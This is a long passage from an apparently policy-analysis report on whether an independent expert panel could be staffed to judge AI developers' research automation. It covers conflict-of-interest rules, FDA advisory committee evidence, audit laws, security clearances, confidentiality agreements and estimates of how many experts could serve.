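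Federal law on conflicts of interest is stricter than any of these standards, because breaking it is a crime. Under section 208 of title 18 of the United States Code, an official may not take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that affects her financial interests. The rule also covers the financial interests of her spouse, her minor children, her employer and any organisation with which she is negotiating about a job. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years if she broke the law wilfully. If the METR evaluator had been a government official, the evaluator would have had to leave the assessment or get a waiver because of the talks with Anthropic.

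Section 208 applies to CAISI's staff and to members of official panels that advise the government, but not to METR or private auditors. A regulation exempts officials' small holdings, normally up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares in the companies that a specific case affects. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is 180 shares, so the former researcher with 50,000 shares in the earlier example would be far over the limit. The exemption would not cover OpenAI's shares, because they are not publicly traded.

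There are two main kinds of waiver. Any official can receive the first if her appointing officer decides in writing that her interest is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of her services. A $4 million stake would be unlikely to qualify. The second is only for part-time advisers, called special government employees, who sit on advisory committees. The appointing officer can grant it by certifying that "the need for the individual's services outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest". These advisers may work for the government for up to 130 days a year. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, or about 55 working days, so a committee could do a job of that length within the limit.

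The advisers' waiver is attractive in a field with a few dozen experts, but it is also the waiver most likely to fail there. The scarcer an expert's skill, the stronger the case for overlooking her shares, so if only one person can interpret Anthropic's training records, the government can justify waiving almost any conflict of interest.

### Drug advisers as a test of waivers

The FDA asks committees of outside doctors, statisticians and others to vote on questions about new drugs, and it usually follows the votes, though it doesn't have to. Many of the best specialists have worked for drug companies, so the agency has long relied on conflict-of-interest waivers to let them take part. It also publishes transcripts of the meetings. The committees are therefore the best available evidence on what happens when an agency lets experts with ties to drug companies vote.

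*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 drug committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one voter disclosed a financial tie at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of committee members recused themselves. Of the research contracts and grants, 23% were worth more than $100,000, and 30% of the investments were worth more than $25,000.

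The researchers separated ties to the company whose drug was under discussion from ties to its competitors. They found only a weak relationship between some kinds of tie and the votes, which appeared under one statistical method but not another. When they recounted the votes without the members who had ties, the margin became less favourable to the drug at most meetings, but the majority position stayed the same at every meeting. Lurie worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had long criticised the agency, so he had no obvious reason to play down the effect.

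This is reassuring about the FDA, but less so about a small panel, where one biased vote is more likely to change the result. If the other 12 members of a 13-member committee are each equally likely to vote either way, the thirteenth member's vote decides the result 23% of the time. On a panel of five, one vote decides it 38% of the time.

In 2007, Congress limited conflict-of-interest waivers for FDA advisory committee members to cases where a committee needed the member's expertise, and told the agency to grant them less often each year. Patient groups and companies complained that the FDA was struggling to find qualified members, and in 2012 Congress removed the caps. The FDA could not keep reducing waivers for more than five years without a political fight over expertise, even though American medicine has far more specialists than AI evaluation does.

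Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) examined a much longer run of votes, 15,739 cast by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Its main advance was to distinguish members with ties only to the drug's sponsor from members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. It used a statistical model to compare each group with members who had no ties, and reported the results as odds ratios. The last column below converts these ratios to probabilities, assuming that a member without ties is equally likely to vote for or against the sponsor.

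| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with a member without ties | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor only | 1.49 times | 60% |
| The sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times, which could be due to chance | 54% |
| A seat on the sponsor's advisory board, and on no competitor's | 4.97 times | 83% |

Ties to a single company predicted votes in its favour, but ties to many companies did not. Competing interests may partly cancel, or a specialist whom every company wants may not depend on any of them. The estimate for members with many ties, 1.16, could be due to chance, but it is also compatible with a moderate bias. The study also can't establish that the ties caused the votes, since a company may recruit doctors who already think well of its drug. The advisory-board figure is large, though it probably reflects few people, and it suggests that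 a working relationship may matter more than the money.

In AI, this distinction counts against the most obvious candidates. A researcher who spent four years at Anthropic and kept her shares has the kind of exclusive tie that predicted votes in the FDA data. Someone who worked at both Google DeepMind and OpenAI and has consulted for Anthropic looks worse on a disclosure form. A rule that counted ties would therefore favor the first researcher, even though the second may be the safer judge.

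But competing financial interests may not cancel out when a panel judges AI research. One drug's approval usually helps its maker and hurts competitors, so a member with shares in both has financial reasons to vote either way. A finding that Anthropic had crossed a research threshold could bring regulation that slowed every developer. Someone with shares in all of them would then have a financial reason to resist the finding and none to support it. Before relying on Pham-Kanter's result, a panel would have to ask whether its finding would affect one company or the whole industry.

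Advisers can also receive money after they vote. In 2018 the journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* on 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on drugs it went on to approve. Forty of them later received more than $10,000 from the drugs' makers or from competitors, as pay or as research support. Section 208 covers a job that an adviser is already negotiating, but not a payment that nobody has yet offered.

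### Selling the interest

An expert who sells her shares in a company no longer loses money if her assessment lowers their price. Selling also removes this conflict from later cases, whereas an expert who recuses herself must do so each time the company comes up. Divestment does not remove conflicts that arise from friendships, loyalty or the prospect of a job. An expert who sold early and then saw the price rise might even resent the company.

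How many experts a divestment rule excludes depends mostly on whether they can sell their shares. At present most holders of OpenAI or Anthropic shares can't sell freely, so the rule would exclude many willing people for reasons unrelated to their honesty. Developers could fix this by promising to buy back, at the latest price, the shares of anyone whom a recognised evaluator or a government appoints as a judge. The buyback would have to be automatic, because a company that decided case by case could veto a judge by refusing to buy.

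Tax is another obstacle. Suppose the former researcher sells her 50,000 shares at $83 and nearly all of the $4.15 million is profit. At the top federal rate of 23.8% on long-term gains, she owes about $990,000 before any state tax. She would have paid it one day anyway, but now she can't choose when. Full-time officials who have to sell to comply with conflict rules can get a certificate that postpones the tax, as long as they put the money into government bonds or diversified funds. Special government employees are not eligible, so a CAISI employee could get a certificate but a part-time member of an expert panel could not. Staff of METR or any other private evaluator are not eligible either.

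Giving control of assets to someone else is a poor substitute for selling them. In a blind trust, a trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what he has bought or sold. But an owner who puts Anthropic shares into the trust knows they are there until the trustee sells them, and federal rules treat them as hers until then.

### Barring people with ties

The European Union has the broadest independence rule for individual experts. Under Article 68 of its AI Act, the European Commission selects a scientific panel to advise the EU AI Office. Members must show "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must make a public declaration of interests. The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Members can alert the AI Office if they suspect a model poses a serious risk, and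 the Office can appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf.

Read literally, a requirement of independence from "any provider of AI systems" would exclude far more people than a ban on owning shares in one developer, because thousands of companies provide AI systems. On that reading, it would exclude a professor who advises a start-up selling software for reading X-rays, even though the start-up has no stake in whether Anthropic has automated its research. The Commission can still fill 60 places from the whole of AI science, because most of the work requires general expertise. If it wanted six people who could estimate how fast a particular company's research was progressing, it would probably have to relax the rule or choose people without recent experience of frontier training.

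*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls it "impractical and undesirable" to exclude everyone with past ties to developers, because the pool of experts is so small. It proposes that developers and evaluators agree on terms for independence, access and security before an assessment begins, and that more than one evaluation organisation take part where a single one lacks the expertise. It also suggests contractual cooling-off periods, though mainly to protect the companies' secrets.

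A bar on conflicts of interest makes more sense for organisations than for people, and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter sets one for organisations. An organisation can usually give up a contract, and another can take its place, but a person can't undo having worked at OpenAI.

Kalkar and colleagues write that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. They cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, that the outlook evaluators share with developers' staff could produce a "monoculture". Excluding shareholders from that group would not make the views of the remaining members more varied.

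### What the audit laws require

Lawmakers began to require or encourage outside assessment in 2026, and several of the new laws and bills contain the word "independent". The table shows where they stood as of October 2026, based mainly on a survey by Kalkar and colleagues.

| Measure | Status | Requirement for assessors | Requirement for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | To win state designation, show "expertise, independence, and documented methods" | None; assessment is voluntary |
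| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Register with the state by 2029 | None described |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies | Commission an audit every year from 2028 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | To win a licence, be independent of the AI industry | None; the licence is voluntary |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Hold a licence from CAISI | Undergo an audit twice a year |
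| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Hold a licence through the Department of Commerce | Undergo an assessment every six months |

Illinois is the only state in the table that requires anything of developers. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July. It applies from 1 January 2028 to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must also publish summaries of their audits. AVERI, Brundage's nonprofit, endorsed the bill.

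The law, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires a developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". Since the developer chooses and pays the auditor, "financially independent" can't mean taking no money from the developer. It presumably means owning no shares in the company and not relying on it for too much income, but someone will have to decide how much is too much. Accenture, Anthropic's business partner, would be an early test if Anthropic hired it for the Illinois audit.

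The audit checks compliance with the law, which mainly requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. An auditor could do this by checking that the company followed its own procedure for deciding whether a model had crossed a research threshold, without judging whether it had. Lawyers and management consultants can check a procedure, which makes the first audits much easier to staff but much less useful for determining how far a company has automated its research.

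California's approach is less strict. SB 813 creates a designation that evaluators can apply for, but developers do not have to use designated evaluators. Much will depend on how the state's Government Operations Agency, which grants the designations, interprets "independence". If it copies AEF-1, an organisation could qualify even if some of its staff held shares in developers, provided they recused themselves when necessary. If it copies the European panel's rules, METR might not qualify, since several of its staff came from developers. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state, which will identify them but may reveal little about whom they depend on.

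The Ohio bill would let the state withdraw a licence from an organisation that lost its independence. This is a stronger incentive than most of the voluntary rules offer, since an evaluator would have to stay independent after it won the licence. But the bill would also let each licensed body choose which risks to assess, so a body could easily leave out research automation.

The federal bills would matter more for the central question because they would require assessment every six months by government-licensed bodies. The FRONTIER AI Act would also have CAISI develop the evaluation standards. A licensing authority could write detailed rules on shares, fees and past employment and enforce them on every evaluator. Neither bill had become law by October. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to start again.

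The EU already has a binding law, and developers can sign a code of practice to show they comply with it. Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety chapter requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The drafters evidently foresaw a shortage, because the code excuses developers that searched early enough and found none. Its example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 working days. Few people can judge research automation, so a developer could search in good faith, receive no suitable applications and carry on with its own assessment.

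## Security clearances and confidentiality agreements

An expert who has sold her shares and declared her other ties still needs a security clearance from the government to see classified evidence, and a confidentiality agreement with a company to see its secrets.

### When a panel needs clearances

METR's staff did not need clearances to assess Anthropic in the autumn. Training records, benchmark scores and headcounts belong to the company, and the US government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced for it. A panel deciding only whether Anthropic had crossed its research threshold could do all its work under contract.

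Classified evidence matters more for deciding how to respond to a finding than for reaching one. Anthropic's promise to delay development depends on how close its competitors are, and some of the best evidence about Chinese competitors is probably in intelligence reports. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to collect and analyse more information on foreign AI development. A panel advising on a delay would want to read their reports.

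A panel may also need clearances because it belongs to a government body that combines company data with intelligence. Its designers could require fewer clearances by keeping the company data separate and clearing only the members who read the intelligence. Federal rules already discourage agencies from clearing people just so they can move around a secure building.

### How to get a clearance

President Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (1995) sets out the basic rules for security clearances. People cannot apply for themselves; a federal agency or a contractor already approved for classified work has to sponsor them. The order covers outside experts and consultants as well as employees, so an agency could sponsor a professor who sits on a part-time panel. The sponsor must show a "demonstrated, foreseeable need for access" and may not request more clearances than it requires. The government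 could therefore clear the members of a panel it plans to use, but not every AI expert in case one turns out to be useful.

The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire. According to *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, a Homeland Security Newswire article by a former intelligence official, investigators may look into her jobs, finances, foreign contacts, travel, criminal record and drug use, and may interview her neighbours, friends and family. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students, describes drug use as a key screening factor. That could affect researchers in the San Francisco area, since California allows cannabis and federal law does not.

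After the investigation, trained officials decide whether to trust the applicant, a step the government calls adjudication. They must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes 85% of these decisions for the federal government, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

A security clearance makes an expert eligible to see classified information up to a certain level, usually Secret or Top Secret. Before she sees any, she must sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know" the particular material. The most sensitive work belongs to special access programmes, and the agency that runs each one sets its own admission procedure. The agency holding the best intelligence on a Chinese developer could still refuse to show it to a panel member with a Top Secret clearance.

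A security clearance investigation does not establish whether an expert is independent of AI developers. Investigators look for debts, unexplained wealth and foreign ties that somebody could use against her. A former Anthropic researcher with $4 million in company shares can easily explain her wealth, so she could pass and still have a large financial stake in the outcome of an assessment of AI research automation.

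### How long it takes

| Measure | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors, average of all cases | 243 days | 197 days |
| of which starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| of which investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| of which adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |
| Whole government, fastest 90% of cases, January to March 2026 | 148 days | 85 days |
| Government target | 75 days | 40 days |

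The contractor figures are DCSA's latest, as reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. The other two rows come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. The council, a group of senior officials who oversee vetting, uses wider categories that include other sensitive jobs. Its figures are lower partly because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases, though it has begun to count every case in its investigation figures.

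Both sets of figures warrant some caution. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found errors in the clearance statistics for mid-2024, including a calculation mistake by DCSA. It also found that part of the time spent starting a case was not measured.

A security clearance takes 243 days, about three times as long as METR's whole assessment of Anthropic. An expert whose knowledge of training methods stays current for 12 to 18 months could spend about half of that time waiting for clearance. Until it came through, she could work only on the panel's unclassified evidence.

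The government has quicker routes than a full investigation. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* estimates that about 80% of the workers it vets start on a preliminary decision, before the full investigation ends. Starting work does not by itself give them access to classified information. Temporary access requires a written justification and covers only specified categories of material. Agencies may also restore a clearance without a new investigation if the person left government within the past two years and passed an investigation within the past five. Someone who recently left CAISI and held a clearance there could therefore join a panel quickly.

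A president can grant access before the normal clearance process is complete. In January 2025, Trump authorised interim Top Secret access for incoming officials for up to six months. Homeland Security Newswire, citing a report by MS Now, describes an aide who then worked in the White House for more than a year without completing the normal process. A government that made it a priority could presumably clear an expert panel within weeks, but it could also use this discretion to speed up clearances for experts it liked and leave others waiting.

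### Who is not eligible

Only US citizens can hold a full clearance. The main exception is a Limited Access Authorization, which an agency can grant to a foreigner with special expertise when it has compelling reasons. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the authorization goes no higher than Secret, covers one programme or project and ends when that work is finished. DCSA nevertheless requires the same investigation level as for Top Secret.

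The executive order adds two relevant conditions. Investigators must be able to examine the previous ten years of a foreign researcher's life, and she may see nothing that the United States would not release to her own country. Under those limits, a British researcher might still learn a good deal, but a Chinese researcher would learn almost nothing, especially about Chinese AI. An agency head can make exceptions, but few would want to justify to Congress an exception for a Chinese researcher.

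There seems to be no published count of AI researchers in the United States by citizenship. The best substitute is a study by the think tank MacroPolo, which tracked authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the top fifth of researchers working at American institutions in 2022, 37% had earned their first degree in the United States, 38% in China, and the rest elsewhere.

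About 63% of the researchers had studied abroad, but many of them will have become citizens since. If half have, which is a guess, about 32% of the researchers would be ineligible for a clearance. If only a quarter have, the share rises to 47%. A few Americans take their first degree abroad and some foreigners take theirs in the United States, so the figures could be off in either direction.

The citizenship rule probably excludes a disproportionate share of the people with the most recent knowledge. Foreign students on temporary visas earn more than half of American doctorates in computer science, and immigrants normally have to hold permanent residence for five years before applying for citizenship. A researcher who came for her doctorate and then spent four years training models at a developer may be an ideal judge and still be years from citizenship. By the time she qualifies, she may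 have been away from frontier training for too long.

Britain puts more weight on residence than on nationality. Foreigners can hold British clearances, though some posts are open only to British citizens. Departments normally expect five years' residence for Security Check, which is needed for regular access to secret material, and ten for Developed Vetting, which is needed for top secret. UK AISI has asked in its job advertisements for a basic background check and preferred people eligible for a counter-terrorist check, with higher levels only for some posts. A recent arrival from China or India would have trouble getting the higher clearances in either Britain or the United States. A German who had lived in London for six years could work on secret material in Britain, but American rules would exclude her.

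### The government can take a clearance back

A clearance creates a new tie between an expert and the government that appoints her, because the government can also remove her access to the evidence. Under the 1995 order, someone whose clearance an agency revokes can see the reasons and the documents behind them, as far as security allows, and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. But the head of an agency can skip these steps by deciding that they would endanger national security, and no one can appeal that decision.

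An agency can end an expert's access to classified documents without revoking her clearance or damaging her reputation. It only has to decide that she no longer needs access, and the order makes that decision "conclusive".

Courts rarely intervene in clearance decisions. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court confirmed the president's broad authority over clearances. Foretek (2026) reports in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* that in May a government lawyer went much further, arguing before a federal appeals court that a president could revoke a clearance because of the holder's race or religion, or for refusing to pay a $1 million bribe, and that no court could review it.

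Losing a clearance has become a practical concern since 2025. In March of that year, Trump moved to strip clearances from former President Biden and other opponents, and from Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026) reports that the order named 15 people. Zaid sued and won, and Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026) reports that he regained full access in January 2026. He had gone about ten months without it, nearly four times as long as METR's assessment took.

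In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced on social media that 37 more current and former officials would lose their clearances, accusing them of politicising intelligence. Hannah (2026), one of the 37, writes in *Purged by Tweet* that he had worked in intelligence for 41 years and heard the news from a friend. A year later he still didn't know what he had supposedly done. He thinks the purpose was to frighten those still serving into silence.

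Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, lost his clearance on 7 August 2026. He had told the New York Times that the time spent converting a Qatari jet into Air Force One was too short for the normal modifications. The Pentagon accused him of disclosing classified information. He denied it and told reporters that he was "completely mystified", according to CBS News' *Pentagon revokes security clearance of former Air Force chief*. Outsiders cannot settle who is right because the Pentagon has not said which information it means. A panel member would be in a similar position if she later commented publicly on a subject on which she had also seen secrets.

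A case from April 2025 is closer to an evaluator's situation. Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former government cybersecurity chief who had vouched for the 2020 election, and to suspend the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. Krebs resigned within days. An evaluator whose staff held clearances would have to consider whether one outspoken employee could lead to all the others losing their access.

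All these people were officials, lawyers or critics whom the president already regarded as opponents. The great majority of clearance holders have kept theirs, and no AI evaluator seems to have lost one this way. But a finding on research automation has political consequences. An administration that opposes regulation may dislike a finding of "crossed", while one quarrelling with a particular developer may want it. An evaluator who knows what happened to Zaid and Kendall can tell which finding is safer without being threatened.

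### Review for life

The nondisclosure agreement that every clearance holder signs has no end date. A government briefing reproduced by The Black Vault, a site that collects official documents, says the agreement was made a contract so that the government can sue over a breach. At this level, holders must keep classified facts secret but can otherwise write what they like, though they should ask if they are unsure whether something is classified.

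People with access to sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods, sign a second, stricter agreement. It requires them, for life, to submit any writing related to that information for official review before they show it to anyone without clearance. The agency has up to 30 working days to respond. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the earnings from a book that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had not submitted for review, even though the government did not claim that the book revealed any secrets.

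A researcher who read one intelligence file on Chinese training runs would probably have to submit her later articles on Chinese AI to the government for review before publication, even those she wrote from public papers. This requirement would still apply when she changed jobs, whereas Anthropic's power to redact METR's assessment covered only one report. An academic who needs to publish quickly may refuse the clearance because of the review requirement alone. A Secret clearance without access to intelligence would restrict her much less.

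### Company secrets

Confidentiality agreements with developers apply to far more experts than clearances do, because nearly all the evidence on research automation is private. Reuters saw one contract that lets a developer stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information. Such terms are common in the technology industry.

Evaluators also have their own confidentiality rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels, from public to "internally siloed". At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR also tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers. These rules are sensible because one leak could end METR's access everywhere. But they prevent a METR statistician outside the Anthropic team from checking her colleagues' work, and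 they leave the team members, who know the most about that work, least free to debate it publicly.

Former employees of AI companies can still be bound by agreements they made there. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released most former staff from those terms. McCandlish acknowledged that year that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and promised not to enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. Former staff of both companies still have a duty to protect trade secrets, and that duty normally lasts for as long as the information stays secret.

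Suppose a former OpenAI engineer joins a panel that is assessing whether Anthropic's faster pace could come from a change of training method, as OpenAI's apparently did in 2024. She knows how much of OpenAI's gain came from the new method and how long it lasted, which is the evidence the panel most lacks, but her confidentiality agreement bars her from sharing it. She can say that she thinks a one-time jump is unlikely, but the others must either trust her or ignore her.

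A former OpenAI employee on a panel judging the company would already know much of the evidence, but she could not discuss anything OpenAI had not also given the other members unless it released her in writing. Federal trade-secret law protects people who report suspected crimes to officials in confidence, but a company breaks no law by crossing a threshold it set for itself. IFP wants Congress to protect whistleblowers who report on automated AI research. That would help an employee raise an alarm, but a law would have to go further to let a former employee explain a training method to a panel, perhaps by requiring developers to sign a standard release for anyone an official body appoints.

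### One developer at a time

In October 2026 the developers and evaluators were discussing a rule that would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, according to one of Reuters' unnamed sources. METR now has staff at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so there is evidently no ban on whole organisations, though there may be one on individuals.

Even a ban on individuals would substantially increase the number of experts needed. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff, or 12.5 person-days a week. The example below assumes that five developers each need that much work all year round, from six kinds of expert. The total for each developer is METR's figure, but the division of labour is invented.

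| Expert | Days a week at each developer | People needed if they may share their time | People needed if each may work at only one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team leader | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Statistician | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Interviewer | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Specialist in training methods | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Economist | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Survey researcher | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 12.5 | 14 | 30 |

The total roughly doubles. The number of training specialists, who are the hardest to find, rises from one to five, and each would have four spare days a week. They could spend that time on research or unclassified public data, but not on the work that only they can do.

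Fewer evaluators are needed if the assessments don't overlap. An assessment takes about eleven weeks, so a team of six could complete four in a year, and two teams, or 12 people, could cover five developers. However, each developer would go most of the year without an evaluator inside. If the developers also required a three-month gap between assignments, each team could complete only two assessments a year, so covering all five would take three teams, or 18 people.

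A ban would also remove the people best able to compare companies, such as those who could explain why METR's estimate of the acceleration fell when it included other developers' models. Accounting firms audit competing clients by using separate teams, which takes far more staff than METR has. Companies planning a merger sometimes use a "clean team", a few outsiders who see both sides' confidential figures and report only agreed totals. Three or four people could do that for the five developers if they promised not to join any of them for a time and the developers accepted the same people. Each developer could then block someone from evaluating its rivals as well as itself.

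## Can an independent panel be staffed

A strictly independent panel needs people who have the skill, don't work for the developers, own no shares in them, take no money from them, can get a security clearance and have time to serve. Nobody has published figures for all these conditions, so every number in this count is an assumption, including the 2,000 people it starts with.

| Condition | Assumed share who meet it | People left |
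|---|---|---|
| Has the skill | Starting figure | 2,000 |
| Works outside the developers | 10% | 200 |
| Owns no equity in a developer | 50% | 100 |
| Has no consulting or funding tie | 60% | 60 |
| Can get a clearance | 50% | 30 |
| Is available | 1 in 3 | 10 |

Ten people could fill a nine-member panel with one in reserve. Whoever appointed the panel would have almost no choice of members, and if two people declined, it would be short. Separate panels for five developers, running at the same time, would need 45 people.

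Lawmakers are adding to the demand for experts. The FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment of each developer every six months, or ten a year for five developers. Kalkar and colleagues also list a pilot programme Connecticut approved in May 2026 that lets the state select up to five IVOs, which would need some of the same experts.

### Which condition matters most

Each condition multiplies the count by a share, so dropping a condition divides the count by that share.

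| Condition dropped | People left |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Works outside the developers | 100 |
| Is available | 30 |
| Owns no equity | 20 |
| Can get a clearance | 20 |
| Has no consulting or funding tie | 17 |

Admitting people who work for developers would not help, although it appears to be the most helpful change. They would fail the next two conditions, because their salaries are a funding tie and nearly all of them hold shares or options.

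Of the remaining requirements, availability matters most, and funding can increase it. If a foundation or government paid experts to take leave, and two in three could then serve instead of one in three, the count would rise to 20. A panel that decides only whether a company has crossed its own threshold does not need clearances, and dropping that requirement would double the count again, to 40. Together, these changes would supply nearly enough experts for five panels without weakening their independence from developers.

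The result is sensitive to small errors in the five shares because the errors multiply. If each share were a fifth higher than assumed, 25 people would remain, compared with three if each were a fifth lower.

### What published figures do to the count

The starting figure of 2,000 is plausible for AI researchers at the developers, since more than 1,300 employees signed the July letter, but it is too high for people who could judge research automation. Tom's Guide reports that the film *The AI Doc* puts the number of people working on artificial general intelligence at more than 20,000 and the number focused on AI safety at fewer than 200. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the UK AISI's technical staff of more than 100, unless the film defines safety work narrowly, so neither figure is much help.

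The earlier estimate that a few hundred technical people test models outside the developers supports the 200 in the table, but probably only a few dozen of them know research automation well. If 36 replaces 200 and the other shares stay the same, fewer than two people remain.

The citizenship estimates in the previous section imply that between 53% and 68% of researchers at American institutions could apply for a security clearance. An assumed pass rate of 50% allows for some who fail or refuse. The numbers for equity, funding ties and availability remain guesses because there are no figures for them.

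### Why multiplying the shares misleads

Multiplying the percentages in the table is correct only if the conditions are unrelated, so that people without equity are as likely as shareholders to take consulting fees, get a clearance and have free time. If the conditions are related, anywhere from 0 to 66 of the 200 outsiders could meet all of them. Only one in three meets the strictest condition, availability, so the total reaches 66 if everyone who fails another condition also fails that one. It could be zero if different people fail each condition.

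Some overlaps between the conditions enlarge the pool. For example, a former employee with shares is also more likely to consult for the company. If 80% of people without equity have no consulting or funding tie, compared with 40% of shareholders, the average is still 60%, but 80 people pass both conditions instead of the 60 who would if the two conditions were unrelated. Other overlaps shrink the pool. Outsiders who have never held developer equity include many recent doctoral graduates from abroad, who can't get American clearances. If only 35% of the 80 could get one, 28 would remain, slightly fewer than the 30 in the table.

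The most damaging overlap is between skill and equity. Suppose 40 of the 200 outsiders have recently worked on a large training run, and only four of them have no shares. Suppose 96 of the other 160 have none, so that half of the 200 still have no equity, as the table assumes. Simple multiplication would put two people with recent training experience in the final ten. But applying the remaining conditions to the four who have that experience and no shares leaves an expected 0.4 people. The panel could fill all nine seats without anyone who had recently worked on a large training run.

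### The case that a strictly independent panel cannot be staffed

According to the best available figures, the pool is closer to two people than to ten, and most ways of enlarging it create new ties to developers. A researcher can gain current knowledge by working inside a developer, but then the developer has trained her and may want to hire her. Another option is to relax the independence rules, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did with its waivers, in a profession with far more specialists.

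Having others explain the evidence does not obviously solve this, because the people who understand it best work for the company being judged. Apollo Research, an AI evaluator, writes that developers know more about investigating their own training runs than outsiders "can feasibly build up". The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but do not replace them. An outside panel would therefore depend on Anthropic's staff to say which training runs are comparable, and even an honest employee could unknowingly mislead it.

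The panel would also have less time with the evidence than the investigators. A hearing in the fourth week of METR's assessment might have relied on a view of the bottlenecks that METR had abandoned by the tenth week. Even experts disagree about what ordinary model tests mean. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not yet worked out how to evaluate the simplest form of AI effectively. Panel members without expertise in AI evaluation would have little basis for choosing between rival interpretations.

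Time is also a problem. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes that each developer publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. METR's assessment took 11 weeks. If a panel then needed six more weeks to hear witnesses, deliberate and write up its verdict, checking would take 17 weeks, or about four months. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so the verdict would probably concern models the company had already replaced.

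People may not believe a panel of generalists. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which participants rated technical expertise the most important condition for credible verification. A developer that disliked the panel's conclusion could say, with some justification, that the members had not understood the evidence.

### The case that it can, if others explain the evidence

Judges rule on patent and medical negligence cases without being engineers or doctors. Both sides bring experts, and the judge decides which account the evidence supports. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an outside body that would similarly judge the answers developers give and leave the technical work to others. One of their precedents is Sweden's Council on Legislation, in which senior judges review draft laws that others have written.

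The November dispute between METR and Anthropic suggests how much of a finding a competent outsider could settle. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, while Anthropic concluded from the same figures that they had not. They disagreed mainly about what to conclude from an uncertain number.

METR estimated from benchmarks that Anthropic's pace was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the interval is treated as a probability distribution for the true pace, with a normal curve fitted to the logarithms, the chance that the pace was above two is just under 40%. A panel would therefore say "crossed" if its standard were a one-in-three chance, but not if its standard were "more likely than not". Choosing between those standards requires judging how bad each kind of mistake would be, and training engineers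 have no special expertise in that.

A panel could also read Anthropic's policy and question the people who wrote it to settle whether its baseline is the pace before AI helped or what the pace would be today without AI.

Generalists find it much harder to judge how much of the speed-up AI caused, but a panel may not always need to know. If the threshold is twice the pace the company would have today without AI, and AI supplied 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, the measured pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one. This is because the company would be moving at 1.33 times its old pace without AI. METR's central estimate is 1.9, which is below two even if AI caused the whole increase. A panel could therefore rule on that estimate without settling AI's share. It would need the specialists only if it gave real weight to the upper part of METR's range, which runs to 3.

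If members need only follow an argument about evidence, the pool is much larger. Assume there are 3,000 statisticians, economists, engineers and judges with relevant experience. Assume that 95% have no equity in a developer and have never worked at one, 90% of those take no developer money, 60% of those could get a clearance, and one in 20 of those would agree to serve. About 77 people remain, enough for a nine-member panel at each of five developers with 32 in reserve. All of these inputs are guesses too, but the pool would still fill one panel if only one in 150 agreed to serve.

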